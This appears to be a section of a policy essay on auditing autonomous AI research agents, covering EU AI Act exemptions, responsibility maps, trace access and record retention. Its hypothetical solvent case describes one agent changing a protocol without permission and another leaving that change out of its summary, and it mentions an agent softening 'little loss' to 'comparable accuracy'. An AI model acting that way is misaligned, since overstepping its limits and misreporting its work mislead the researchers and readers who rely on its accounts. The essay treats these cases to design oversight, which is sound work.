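Many autonomous research systems are also exempt from the EU AI Act. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, along with their output. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on an AI system before it reaches the market or goes into service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

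The hardest case is an AI company that uses an unreleased model for its own research. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the Act covers such use. The Act does not explicitly mention internal use, whereas California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from it. Pistillo proposes reading the Act as applying to a model used inside the company, unless the company developed and deployed it solely for scientific research and development. On that reading, a company could not claim the exemption for a model that also screened its job applicants.

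| System | Does the Act apply? | Do the logging and oversight articles apply? |
|---|---|---|
| One that a university built and uses only for science | No | No |
| A general coding agent that a laboratory uses for experiments | Yes | No, unless the laboratory puts it to a high-risk use |
| An AI company's internal research agent | Disputed | No, if it only does research |
| A research agent that also ranks job applicants | Yes | Yes, from December 2027 |
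| High-risk AI in a regulated product that a research agent helped to design | Yes, to the product | Yes, from August 2028, but only for the product |

The limits of the Act's research exemptions may become clearer, since interested parties have asked for guidance on them, particularly for pre-clinical research and medical products, according to the European Commission's portal Interoperable Europe. The Act's preamble, reproduced by the AI Act Explorer, says that research should in any event follow recognised ethical and professional standards. Universities, funders and journals will therefore have to decide what a trace should contain for most autonomous research.

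### Responsibility maps

An institution can also decide in advance who is responsible for what. King (2026), who worked on the original Robot Scientist, argues in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that it is too simple to blame whichever scientist pressed the final button, because model developers, laboratory operators, institutions and users each know and control different things. A party's responsibility should depend on how much control it had over the action, whether it knew of the risk or could have foreseen it, whether it could have prevented the harm, and what formal duties it had.

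These criteria overlap with Hu and colleagues' formula, but King does not turn them into numerical shares. He wants every autonomous system to have a "responsibility map". Before the system starts work, the institution would write down:

- who may authorise each class of experiment
- who monitors the work
- who can suspend the system
- who verifies its conclusions
- who investigates failures
- who reports incidents
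- who is legally and ethically accountable.

Such a map takes little work to make and prevents many later arguments, because after a failure nobody can claim to have thought that someone else was checking the conclusions. But it could turn a junior researcher into a moral crumple zone if an institution enters the same postdoc under every heading. King says a human approver needs adequate information, time, authority and competence. The map should therefore state how many runs each person must cover, so that people can see an impossible workload before anything goes wrong.

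In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect research agents at different institutions to delegate work to one another under automated contracts. One institution's agent might design an experiment that another's robots carry out. After a failure, people would review the traces to establish whether liability arose from the design or the execution. Tomašev and colleagues think existing law can handle much of the rest, because it already deals with teams from several institutions. They insist that it should always be clear who or what took each action, and why.

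### One failed experiment

In a hypothetical case, a university's agent designs a test of whether a compound slows the growth of a bacterium, and a commercial laboratory's robots carry it out. The compound does not dissolve in water, so the robots add it in another solvent. The university publishes a positive result, but two other laboratories cannot reproduce it. Investigators find that the bacteria used for comparison received plain water, so the solvent alone might have slowed the growth of the treated bacteria.

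The same mistake could be a fault of design or of execution, depending on what the protocol told the robots to give the comparison group:

| Instruction in the protocol | Kind of fault | Trace entry that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| "Water" | Design | The version of the protocol that the university sent |
| "Solvent without the compound" | Execution | The robot's commands and the labels of the bottles it used |
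| "No treatment" | Disputed | The contract's definition of the phrase, and any question the laboratory's agent asked about it |

Vague instructions like the last one are common. King quotes a yeast protocol that says to shake a culture overnight without giving a speed or duration. He also points out that a robot told to dispense 100 microlitres may dispense a different amount if its calibration has drifted. The trace should therefore record the command and the measured outcome.

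Suppose the protocol did call for solvent, but the bottle ran out at night. The laboratory's agent substituted water and mentioned this in a long run report. The university's agent then summarised the report without mentioning the substitution, and a researcher approved the paper after reading only the summary. To use the responsibility map, investigators would need these entries:

| Question for the investigators | Trace entry needed |
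|---|---|
| Did the person who authorised the experiment approve this protocol? | The approval, with the approver's name and the version approved |
| Who or what replaced the solvent, and why? | The old and new steps, with the agent's reason and its evidence |
| Should the person monitoring the run have noticed? | The empty-bottle alert, its recipient and the time they opened it |
| Could anyone have stopped the run? | The list of people with permission to suspend it, and the times of the alert and the last measurement |
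| Did the person verifying the conclusion have the facts? | The files that person opened before approving the paper |
| Did anyone report the failure promptly? | The first message about a failed replication, and the notice to the journal |
| Who is legally accountable? | The contract and the version of the map in force that day |

The commercial laboratory is liable for the execution because its agent changed the protocol without permission. It probably owes the university a new run. The university still has to answer to readers, since its researcher approved the paper without opening the run report.

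The faulty summary does not fit the division between design and execution. The design was sound, and the laboratory had disclosed its mistake, but the university's agent left the mistake out of the summary. Reporting needs its own category, which would also cover the agent that changed "little loss" to "comparable accuracy" in the study of training schedules.

If a technician received the alert but did nothing for six hours, investigators would need to know whether he could reasonably have responded. The log might show that he was covering 60 runs and received 400 alerts that night, but someone would still have to decide how many alerts are too many. If he had too many, much of the responsibility would move, by King's criteria, to the manager who set the staffing, because the manager had more power to prevent the failure.

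Another difficulty is that the laboratory controls the evidence about its own mistake. ICH's guideline says that a trial's sponsor should not have exclusive control of the data, because it could then change the data undetected. The laboratory could meet a similar standard by sending the university a copy of the log, or at least its hash, when each run ends. Tomašev and colleagues go further and suggest secure hardware that signs each measurement inside the instrument. This would make readings harder to falsify, but it would not reveal that someone had filled a bottle labelled "solvent" with water.

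They also propose holding back part of the income from a discovery until an independent laboratory has reproduced it. In this case, the replication would have exposed the problem before the university received all its money, even if nobody settled who was at fault. The arrangement suits a promising drug better than an ordinary paper, which earns no income. Neither King nor Tomašev and colleagues test whether their proposals lead to fairer decisions.

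### Who may read the traces

People investigating a failure need more access than ordinary readers. FDA inspectors may read and copy a study's required records, but not the quality assurance unit's findings or the actions it recommended. The exemption probably helps staff report problems candidly. A research laboratory could similarly give outside auditors the agent's trace while keeping its own reviewers' notes private.

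An AI company can also limit what outsiders publish about its traces. METR, for example, read the raw reasoning of OpenAI's agents on the company's premises but could publish no more than 30 extracts. METR was investigating the agents' behavior rather than checking a scientific paper, but a journal that wanted to inspect a company's traces might have to accept similar limits.

The journal should not give the company a veto over its report, because the company would be most motivated to use it when the findings were bad. Redactions would be reasonable if the report marked them and said whether the missing material affected the conclusion. A short delay would do little harm if the report concerned training schedules, but it could matter a great deal if doctors were already relying on the result. The agreement should also specify which kinds of records the journal may read, because an agent's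 conversations have limited use without the list of files it opened.

### Confidentiality, privacy and storage

A company may have good reasons both to keep a detailed trace and to hide it. Patent offices in the United States and Britain require a human inventor, so King expects companies to need detailed provenance to show what a person contributed. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a company may keep an invention as a trade secret if the invention has no patentable human contribution. A trace that reveals every failed approach would help a competitor even if the final result were public.

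Some traces would also be dangerous to publish. A record of how an agent tried to alter a pathogen could help someone repeat the work, and the failed attempts would save them time. For sensitive research, Tomašev and colleagues suggest monitored access for people whose identity and institution have been verified, with a record of what each person does. Investigators could still examine a failure, but readers would have to rely on the investigators' report.

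Privacy calls for narrower limits. If a patient's details enter an audit trail by mistake, ICH's guideline allows an edit, as long as the edit and its justification are logged. It also says that participants should have consented to direct access to their records for audits and inspections. The researcher has some claim to privacy too, since a full trace contains everything she typed to the agent. The record should include her instructions and approvals, but a laboratory could redact unrelated remarks before sharing it.

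Publishing everything might not help readers. Tomašev and colleagues concede that the full logs of research agents may be illegible even to experts, and suggest generating readable papers from them as needed. Such a paper could omit an important detail, just as the university's agent omitted the change of solvent. Each statement in the paper should therefore link to the log entry that supports it, and a person with permission should be able to open that entry.

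Storage cost is a weak reason to delete text but a better one to delete large files. At two cents per gigabyte per month, if each of 1,000 runs leaves 100 megabytes of messages, commands and reasons, keeping all of it costs $2 a month. If each run also leaves 500 gigabytes of model weights and raw images, the bill rises by $10,000 a month. A laboratory could keep the text for as long as anyone relies on the paper and delete most large files sooner, after recording their hashes and how to recreate them. It would have to keep data that it could not recreate, such as measurements from a sample that no longer exists.

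Retention periods in existing rules vary widely. For a study submitted in support of an application, the FDA requires records to be kept for at least two years after approval or five years after submission, whichever is shorter. The AI Act's six-month retention period would be too short for most research, because other scientists may need longer to attempt a replication.

For ordinary studies, a sensible default would be to publish the changes to claims and plans, the reasons and approvals for those changes, and hashes of everything else. Editors and investigators could request the full trace in confidence. Readers of the solvent study could then see that the protocol had changed, and an editor could check the reason without the company having to publish its other experiments. If a company would not publish even the list of changes, a journal could reasonably treat its results as unaudited.
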